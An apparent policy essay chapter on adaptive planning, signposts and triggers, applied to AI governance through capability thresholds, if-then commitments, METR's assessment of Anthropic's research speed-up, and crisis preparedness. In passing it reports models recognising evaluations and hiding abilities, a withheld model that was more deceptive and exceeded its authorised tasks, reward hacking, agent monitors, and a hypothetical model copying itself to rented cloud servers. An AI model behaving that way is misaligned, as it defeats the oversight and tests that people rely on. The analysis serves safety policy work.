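People planning a picnic, for example, assume it won't rain. They can't shape the weather, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves.

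Planners can easily dismiss a threat too soon in the second step. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. This assumption failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues say planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause.

To get experts away from current events, the RAND team asked them to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. They had to guess what the Army was now doing, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman. From the questions, the team could see which changes the experts thought would matter, without asking the experts to predict any.

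The same steps work for the standby licensing law in the invented example:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can bring the law into force within weeks | Time taken in a yearly rehearsal | Settle legal disputes in advance | Agree on temporary voluntary limits with developers |
| The most dangerous models come from domestic companies | Gap between domestic models and the best foreign ones | Agree on common standards with allies | Draft rules for companies that use foreign models |

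### Plans with more than one route

Dynamic adaptive planning builds on Dewar's method by preparing later changes to the plan as well. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe it under the name "adaptive policymaking". When a signpost reaches its trigger, planners can respond in four ways:

- defend the plan without changing it, for example by explaining the standby law to worried investors;
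- correct part of it, for example by extending the law to foreign models;
- take advantage of an opportunity, such as a better safety test developed by an ally;
- reassess the whole plan, if the assumptions it most depends on have failed.

This method doesn't include a way to put the actions in order, so Haasnoot and colleagues combined it with another, called adaptation pathways. The central idea of adaptation pathways is the adaptation tipping point, the conditions in which a measure no longer meets its objectives. A dike built for half a meter of sea-level rise reaches its tipping point at half a meter, whether that takes 40 years or 80. The date when a measure reaches its tipping point is called its "sell-by date", and it depends on the scenario.

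Planners then draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, where each line is a measure and each station is a chance to switch to another. In one example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D work for the next century in every scenario. Action B works for only about five years. Action C works for the century in all scenarios but one, where planners would have to switch again. If C is much cheaper than A and D, it may be worth the risk, as long as planners can still switch later.

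Some choices rule out others. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, stores fresh water and drains into the sea. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the lake rise too, so that it still drains by gravity, or keep it at its present level and install large pumps. The pumps would protect against floods, but keeping the lake at its present level would prevent it from storing more water for droughts. A pathways map shows planners such conflicts before they choose.

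### Setting the trigger early enough

A new measure has to be working before the old one fails. The time this takes is called the lead time, and it determines the latest safe date for the trigger:

latest trigger date = date the current measure fails − time to decide − time to build − time to take effect

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that waiting will stop being safe in June 2030. The government needs 6 months to decide on licensing and 15 to pass a law and hire staff, and developers need 3 to comply, so the trigger must come by June 2028. With a standby law, deciding and activating the law might take two months and compliance another three, so the trigger could come as late as January 2030. The government would then have 19 more months to learn whether it needs licenses at all.

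Planners rarely know when a measure will fail, but Haasnoot and colleagues say a rough range is enough. If a dike will fail in 40 to 60 years and replacing it takes 20, work has to begin between 20 and 40 years from now. When being late is much worse than being early, planners should be ready to start by the earliest date.

The trigger also has to allow for how fast the signpost can change. If an indicator doubles every seven months, a two-year lead time requires a trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to four months, the trigger has to be at 1/64 of that level. Officials who receive the figures a year late need to add that year to the lead time.

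Dewar and colleagues offer a test for whether an action can wait. Planners ask whether they will get a warning early enough for the action to work. If they expect no warning, they ask whether they could still act quickly enough after the assumption failed. If the answer to both questions is no, they should consider acting now.

### London's flood defenses

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan applies these ideas to London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences covered by the plan protect 1.42 million people and £321 billion of property.

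The Thames Barrier, the best known of those defenses, is a row of gates that close against storm tides. Walls farther upstream hold back ordinary high tides. As the sea rises, more of these tides would spill over the walls if the barrier stayed open, so it has to close more often. Frequent closures disrupt shipping and leave less time for maintenance, so the agency set a limit of an average of 50 a year.

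The agency follows ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, barrier closures, and the number of people and buildings at risk. It checks them every five years and revises the whole plan every ten. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring work forward or switch to another pathway. The wall heights required in each phase stay the same, and only the dates change.

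The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the results of the first full revision:

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

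The agency now plans to decide on the barrier ten years earlier, because it concluded that planning and approval would take longer and increased the lead time from 20 years to 30. The date for having the new defenses working did not change.

The Environment Agency has good reason not to choose sooner. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes seven options, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. But keeping the options open is difficult, because the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one, and land along the estuary is in high demand.

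The signposts have given mixed results. Sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimeters a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year from 1990. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that this rise was in line with the original plan and gave no reason to change the 2070 date. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but they vary so much naturally that the agency could not tell whether the increase would last.

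The barrier may be wearing out sooner. *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений* (72news.ru) relays a Financial Times report from August 2026 that London may have to replace it between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials said heavy use had worn it down and interfered with repairs. The gates had closed more than 220 times since 1983, including 50 times in 2013–14, and the report included a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035.

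One winter with 50 closures doesn't break a limit that applies to the average, but 50 every year would reach it. Raising the upstream walls would reduce the need for closures, but the deadline for that work is 15 years after the barrier would reach the limit. The agency also plans to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which would prolong its life.

If the report is right, the 2040 decision is too late. With a lead time of 30 years, a replacement that has to work by 2050 or 2060 needed a decision between 2020 and 2030. London took 31 years to build the present barrier after the flood of 1953, as the hydrologist Hannah Cloke notes in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, so 30 years is not an overly cautious estimate.

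The plan makes this problem easier to see because it states the limit on closures and the lead time. But a review every five years can't help unless someone acts on bad news between reviews. The agency plans to reassess the barrier options by 2030, which would be the latest date that still allows a replacement in 2060.

### What an imperfect signpost is worth

In the licensing example, a perfectly reliable early answer about whether progress will accelerate was worth 15 points. Real signposts miss some dangers and give some false alarms. Suppose one gives an alarm 80 percent of the time if Accelerate is coming, and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. The government licenses if it gets an alarm and otherwise waits. With equal weights, there are four possible results:

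| What happens | Chance | Government's choice | Average score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Accelerate, with an alarm | 20% | License | 65 |
| Accelerate, with no alarm | 5% | Wait | 5 |
| Another scenario, with a false alarm | 15% | License | 51.7 |
| Another scenario, with no alarm | 60% | Wait | 78.3 |

The overall average is 68. Waiting without a signpost averages 60, so the signpost adds 8 points. This assumes that the government loses nothing by waiting for the signal and that licensing works as well then as it would have earlier.

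A simple formula shows where the 8 points come from:

value = 15 × detection rate − 20 × false alarm rate

The 15 is the value of a perfectly reliable answer. A false alarm leads the government to license when it should usually have waited, which loses 50 points in Stall and 35 in Slow, and gains 5 in Continue. Each scenario has a one-in-four chance, so the average loss is 20 points.

The formula also helps to set the trigger. A more sensitive trigger catches more real dangers but gives more false alarms. If the trigger detected Accelerate 95 percent of the time with a false alarm rate of 50 percent, the signpost would be worth only 4.25 points. With a stricter trigger that detected Accelerate only 60 percent of the time, but had a false alarm rate of 5 percent, it would be worth 8. This is as much as with the original trigger, which detected Accelerate 80 percent of the time, because the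 stricter trigger gives far fewer false alarms.

Adding a second signpost with the same error rates as the original raises the value to 8.8 points if their errors are independent and the government licenses only when both give an alarm. The second signpost adds nothing if the two always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same data.

Even an accurate signal loses its value if it comes too late. Suppose that by the time the alarm sounds, licensing would score only 25 in Accelerate instead of 65, and building capacity would be no better than waiting. The gain from detecting Accelerate then falls from 12 points to 4, and the losses from false alarms cancel it out exactly. If licensing could no longer help at all, the government should ignore the alarm.

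The delay can also change what the government should do now. The adviser who gives the scenarios chances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent prefers License now, which averages 58.5. Waiting for a timely signal would average 62.1, so even this adviser should wait. If the signal came so late that licensing scored 25 in Accelerate, waiting would average 49.3, and the adviser should license immediately.

### Why signposts fail

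A good signpost is observable, changes early enough to leave time to act, is hard for people with a stake in the result to manipulate, and is tied to a particular decision. Few indicators meet all four criteria.

*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) compares signposts that track outside causes, such as global sea level, with signposts that track results, such as flood damage, for the Dutch flood and water program. Causes often give an earlier and clearer signal, but officials find results more convincing because they relate directly to the plan's goals. On the Thames, however, barrier closures seem to have given a warning that sea level did not, because wear depends on how often the gates close as well as on the sea. Planners are therefore safer watching both kinds of signpost.

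Noise is a particular problem with rare events. A country may wait decades to learn whether extreme floods are becoming more common, so the Dutch team suggests using average river flow in summer as a substitute. Even averages take time to show a trend. In simulations of a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, a statistically clear trend in the shortage of rain appeared between about 2025 and 2035 in half the runs. A trend in average summer flow took about ten years longer to appear.

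Officials can require less certainty for some actions than for others. A weak signal may justify research or buying land, even if only a strong one would justify building a dam. These early steps also shorten the time needed to build the dam if the danger turns out to be real.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Dewar and colleagues mention a military opponent who sends false messages and a buyer who insists that an offer is final. If a developer will need a license once a test score passes the trigger, it has a reason to keep the score low. Governments can reduce this risk by taking their own measurements or using several sources.

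People may also ignore a correct alarm. Shell's planners warned of an oil shock, but many managers did not believe them until the embargo. False alarms make this more likely. Three in seven alarms from the signpost worth 8 points are false, so a minister who has seen one or two false alarms may dismiss the next alarm, even though licensing is still the best response to it. Explaining the error rate in advance would help, as would requiring a minister who ignores an alarm to give reasons publicly.

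Other signposts fail because nobody is responsible for them. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name who will watch each one, since the best observer may work for a different organization. The Dutch program gave the job to a group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy. But the group could only give warnings, and other officials still had to decide what to do and pay for it.

Research on adaptive plans often neglects what to monitor and when to act. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers in depth. Of these, 18 identified indicators to monitor, and 13 also set values to trigger action. Worldwide, few organizations have fully carried out the pathways they designed. Among the obstacles, planning laws are often designed for fixed plans, developers want quick profits, and politicians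 serve short terms. American courts have also rejected adaptive water plans because the plans did not specify how agencies would meet their legal duties.

An adaptive plan should name the trigger, the action, the person responsible and the money available. A plan that says only "monitor and adapt" leaves the hard decisions for later. As with RDM, there is still little proof that adaptive plans lead to better results.

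### When waiting is worse than acting

If a measure's lead time is longer than any warning the government can expect, the government has to act before the signal arrives. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen give the example of flood defenses that take a long time to build, where finishing too late would have severe consequences.

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because the government can't correct the mistake after a missed alarm. With the signpost worth 8 points, Accelerate still has a one-in-13 chance when no alarm comes. Waiting remains the best choice if it scores 5 in Accelerate, but that score may be far too high for a permanent catastrophe.

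Building capacity scores an average of 10 points lower than waiting in the other three scenarios. Without an alarm, those scenarios are together 12 times as likely as Accelerate, so building capacity is worthwhile if it scores more than 120 points higher than waiting in Accelerate. It scores 30 there, so the government should build capacity even without an alarm if waiting would score below −90.

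Since licensing can also do permanent harm, the government should begin with reversible steps that shorten the lead time, such as hiring evaluators and rehearsing the standby law. If it still couldn't respond in time after taking them, it has to choose which irreversible mistake it would rather risk.

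## Capability thresholds as signposts for AI

Several AI developers already use signposts and triggers of this kind in if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if an AI system reaches a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users won't easily be able to get that help from it. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer should delay the model if necessary.

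The grantmaker Open Philanthropy notes that people can agree on such a promise without agreeing on how fast AI will progress. People who expect progress to stall will think the promise is a small burden, while those who expect it to accelerate will think the promise is urgent. In 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

### From a test to a safeguard

An if-then commitment needs a test, a threshold and a safeguard. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a possible test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. If that difference exceeds a threshold the developer set beforehand, the developer has to add the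 safeguard, such as blocking certain answers or protecting the model from theft.

In May 2025, Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices make biological weapons. The company released the model with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic broke an earlier promise with the same release. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define the next level of danger, and the warning signs for it, before training a model that needed these protections. By the time it released Opus 4, it had published a general definition but not the detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in 2024.

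Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for rough commitments that companies revise as they learn, because waiting for mature research on AI risks could take decades. This argument supports improving a test, but it hardly justifies dropping an obligation just as it comes due.

### A threshold met on expectation

Thresholds are harder to define for AI that speeds up AI research, the most likely route to the Accelerate scenario. One threshold in Anthropic's early 2025 policy was a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The threshold is now a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that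 this threshold applies whether the company observes the doubling or only expects it.

In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the highest level for self-improvement required fully automated AI research, such as AI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A threefold speed-up would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's assessment changed within three months. In August it reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). On November 2 it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current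 ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Acting on an expectation makes sense when safeguards take a long time to put in place. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognize a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they could check a test result.

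Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and made any slowdown depend on its rivals' actions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi finds the same position in the company's IPO filing. A company that stops alone may only lose its lead to a less careful competitor, but if every developer waits for the others, none will slow down.

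Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable.

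Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original training date. It also notes that on October 26 the company disclosed a delay of more than a month. The threshold announcement came two weeks later, so it can't have caused that part of the delay.

### What outsiders can check

METR's November assessment is the best outside evidence on whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast.

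That is just under the threshold, but the true figure could easily be above it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. A developer should therefore state in advance whether it will compare the low end, the middle or the high end of an estimate with the threshold. It should use the high end if acting late is much worse than acting early.

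Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because the acceleration is clear only when METR includes unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that the scores of released models are consistent with a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. A government that watches only public models will therefore detect an acceleration late.

METR had far more evidence than it could publish, including scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence and METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. METR could still disclose how much access it had and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

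In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the public can't tell which redactions it justifies.

Even a partly redacted review was useful. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little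 evidence. A government with only the company's reports would have thought the threshold was further away.

### RAND's indicators and triggers

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) matches indicators to the questions on which forecasters disagree. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AI models drafted most of the report, and researchers directed and checked their work.

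| Indicator | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Scores on reasoning tests that memorizing can't solve | Can current methods produce genuine reasoning? |
| Share of AI research that AI automates | Could AI speed up its own development? |
| Productivity and depth of adoption | How soon will new abilities change the economy? |
| Cost of training, and whether more computing power still helps | Are returns diminishing? |
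| Tests of skills that matter for national security | Can AI carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them? |

Sarma and colleagues also give two example triggers. Planners should revise scenarios that assume slow progress if AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

Whether AI has met the first trigger by December 2026 depends mostly on what "on its own" means. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, which is less than two working weeks (about 80 hours). Newer models are more capable, but Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If AI agents spend weeks on a project while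 an engineer checks them every morning, officials could disagree about whether the trigger has been met.

For the second trigger, the answer depends on the measure. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes an index that Anthropic uses to track automation. Together with the company's other figures, it gives very different impressions of how far AI has taken over:

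| Measure at Anthropic in 2026 | Result |
|---|---:|
| Code contributions that Claude wrote in September | Over 90% |
| AI research and development in which Claude takes some part | Over 90% |
| AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times as much |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with AI | About 12 times as high |
| Pace of progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times as fast |

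Claude takes part in far more than half of Anthropic's AI research but leads only about a quarter of it. Leading is closer to what Sarma and colleagues mean by substantial automation, so AI has probably not met the second trigger. It may do so soon, as Todd extrapolated the company's data and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But these data come from one company, and the trigger covers AI research in general.

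The last three rows show why a government shouldn't accept just any measure of speed. Engineers can produce 45 times as much code without making discoveries 45 times as fast, because they still need good ideas and experiments. METR considered the staff's estimates very weak evidence.

### Should a threshold act automatically?

Sarma and colleagues warn against tying their indicators to a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance once AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. Their own triggers lead only to a review of assumptions.

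Defenders of advance commitments draw the opposite lesson from the same history. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical promise from 2020 to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. On this view, people will always find a reason why a threshold doesn't count once they reach it, so they have to bind themselves beforehand.

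The missed milestones are weak evidence against automatic triggers, because governments had not attached any action to them. They do show how easily people can choose a bad threshold. A law that halted AI development when a model passed a bar exam would have caused a disruptive false alarm.

The defenders have a problem too, because a company can release itself from its own commitments, as Anthropic did in February. A promise is harder to drop if a law requires it, or if the company must publicly explain each change before it takes effect. Cheap, reversible steps are the best candidates to trigger automatically. For example, crossing a threshold could bring in outside evaluators immediately, while ministers decide whether to require licenses.

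Test results sometimes change a company's decisions. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

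This was a real sacrifice in a competitive market, but a limited one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding one model is much easier than halting the research that leads to the next, and it doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

### When tests stop working

Developers often justify releasing a model by showing that it fails tests a dangerous model would pass. Once models pass all the tests, this argument no longer works. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that the industry is close to this point. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had reached their limit.

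One suggestion is to test models on unsolved problems, which developers would not run out of as quickly. But a model that fails to settle a famous conjecture may still speed up ordinary research, so failure would not show that it was below a threshold.

Models can also recognize tests, and may then behave better than they do in normal use or hide an ability that would require a safeguard. On Anthropic's automated measure of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models have also become more aware of evaluations. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the test.

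Developers can supplement tests by monitoring what models do as they work. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and found that its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000. Such a rate is useful as a trigger only if the company decides in advance what level would require the agents to stop. The company also needs a separate rule for single incidents, because one successful escape could matter more than thousands of minor violations.

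### Perplexity as a speed limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

To calculate it, developers give the model real text and record the probability it assigned to each piece before seeing it:

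loss = average of −log(probability assigned to the piece that came next)

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity and lower loss.

Unlike an exam, perplexity has no top score that models soon reach. Developers can also measure it early, after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It reflects better training methods as well as greater computing power, whereas a rule based on computing power can miss very capable systems. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to decide which models it covers, but Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train.

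Kaplan replied to the proposal on December 4. The main objection is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for success. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
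| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warned that developers could easily game the measure by staying within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores instead of doing what people want. Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, models divide text into different units and learn from different data.

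Instead of a single limit, Kaplan favors a combination of measures:

- benchmarks for finished models;
- tests of whether models can evade monitoring;
- tracking how much AI speeds up research;
- outside auditors based at the company;
- a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build its successor.

Kaplan works for a competitor and used that company's index, but the comparison is still a strong argument against a limit based on perplexity alone. It is a weaker argument against using perplexity as one signpost among several. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2. Even if that fall can't show how dangerous the finished models are, it would be a good reason for a government to ask for more tests before the next model is ready.

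## Choosing AI governance measures across scenarios

A government can start on some measures before any signpost reaches its trigger. To decide which, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much each depends on when very capable AI arrives. Four investments are useful on any timeline: technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and international forums for coordination. They would help even if a completely different kind of AI replaced today's, because they build institutions that don't depend on one technology.

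Other policies are useful on only some timelines. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if very capable AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues are open to such policies but want officials to say which timeline each one assumes and to reconsider it as evidence arrives.

Even investments that suit any timeline help only if the government finishes them in time. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2029 at the latest, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many preparations might not be ready by then. They advise starting immediately with the preparations that take the least time.

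### Preparing too much and too little

People who want to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI argue that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments regulate in confusion. If the transformation happens in 2050 instead, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will only have paid early for experts and testing tools that it can still use.

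Opponents reply that early action does harm that is harder to see. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that would bankrupt a start-up. Restrictions on open models can leave a few developers with most of the power, and limits on AI can also block its use for defense. Some research never happens, and nobody can count the inventions it would have produced. The argument for early preparation also has no clear stopping point, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any spending on safety.

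The argument that acting too early does less harm than acting too late is stronger for some measures than for others. An evaluation office that opens ten years too early wastes at most its budget, but a licensing law passed ten years too early may do lasting damage that never shows up in statistics. The argument is therefore a good reason to open the office now, but a much weaker reason to require licenses now.

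Sarma and colleagues also recommend different timing for different policy areas. Security measures should be designed for the shorter of the plausible timelines and respond to what AI can do in tests before its release. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, but officials have to build the systems for delivering it before then, because improving unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

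*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) rejects a wait-and-see approach and proposes resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, as the central goal of AI policy. Resilience is useful for dealing with job losses or a cyberattack, but it offers little against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, so governments would still need measures to prevent one.

### Starting from the crisis

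Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. From 2008 to 2020 an influenza pandemic topped the UK's list, but the preparations did not account for a virus spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. Its pilot appears to be the fullest application of these methods to AI policy so far.

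They chose four threats and described each along three axes with two possible values:

| Threat | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Few or many hold the AI | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or hasn't improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorized use or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological threats | Intended or unintended | Authorized use or not | Few or many hold the AI |
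| Cyber threats | Intended or unintended | Few or many hold the AI | AI acts alone or a human approves |

Three axes make eight combinations for each threat, and the team looked for scenarios to cover them. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe. The finished library has just under 30 scenarios.

This procedure keeps planners from filling the list of scenarios with whatever worries them at the time. The US government once used 15 scenarios to work out what its emergency services needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorism could therefore score 80 percent, and one useful in every other emergency only 20 percent, regardless of the real dangers.

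Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system, and the team listed 65 of them. For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, which the team calls gates:

- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores effectiveness and side effects on scales from 1 to 3. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers, and the rater is assessing the capability to shut those computers off. The need is clear, and a government probably couldn't improvise a response because it would need legal powers and contacts at the cloud companies. The rater might give the shutdown a 3 for effectiveness if it would stop every copy, and a 2 for side effects if it would also cut off other customers.

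The government then chooses a rule, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule.

| Rule | What a capability must do in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at only financial and operational cost |
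| No substitute | Help at least partly, where the response would fail without it |
| Worst case | The same as "no substitute", but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

Two coordination capabilities, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. But under the rule that counted only decisive capabilities, mobilizing institutions qualified in just 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system rose to 32 percent, the highest score.

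Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays this stable, a government could act before it agrees on how much risk to accept. The agreement among the rules is less impressive than it looks, because four of the five allow a capability that helps only partly. Under the fifth, which requires more, containment ranked above mobilizing institutions. A government with excellent coordination but no way to shut down a dangerous system would be badly prepared.

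The team judged that governments could improvise only one of the capabilities it rated. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed nearly all of these capabilities at once and had no substitutes for them, so lacking even one could make the response fail. Governments seemed better able to improvise against biological and cyber threats, where they can use existing institutions.

These results are tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings itself instead of asking a large panel of experts. It also gave the scenarios no weights, so the choice of which scenarios to list determined the weighting.

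Mengesha and colleagues checked their crises against the UK government's five scenarios for 2030 and found that each could occur in at least two. They treat this as a sign that the capabilities are worth having across the government's scenarios. But most of the crises couldn't occur in Slow Burn, the slowest of the five, so an official who expects that scenario could reasonably doubt that the preparations are worth the cost. The method also leaves out budgets and triggers, so officials can't use it to decide how much to spend or when.

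Two of the recommendations hardly depend on the ratings. Governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check whether it has working contacts with AI developers, their customers, suppliers and allied regulators. Building these networks beforehand costs little, but in the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had to build them after each crisis had started.

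### What economists expect and favor

The pilot concerned emergencies, but slower economic change also requires policy choices. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its scenarios were much like those in the LEAP survey. On average, the economists gave slow AI progress by 2030 a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent.

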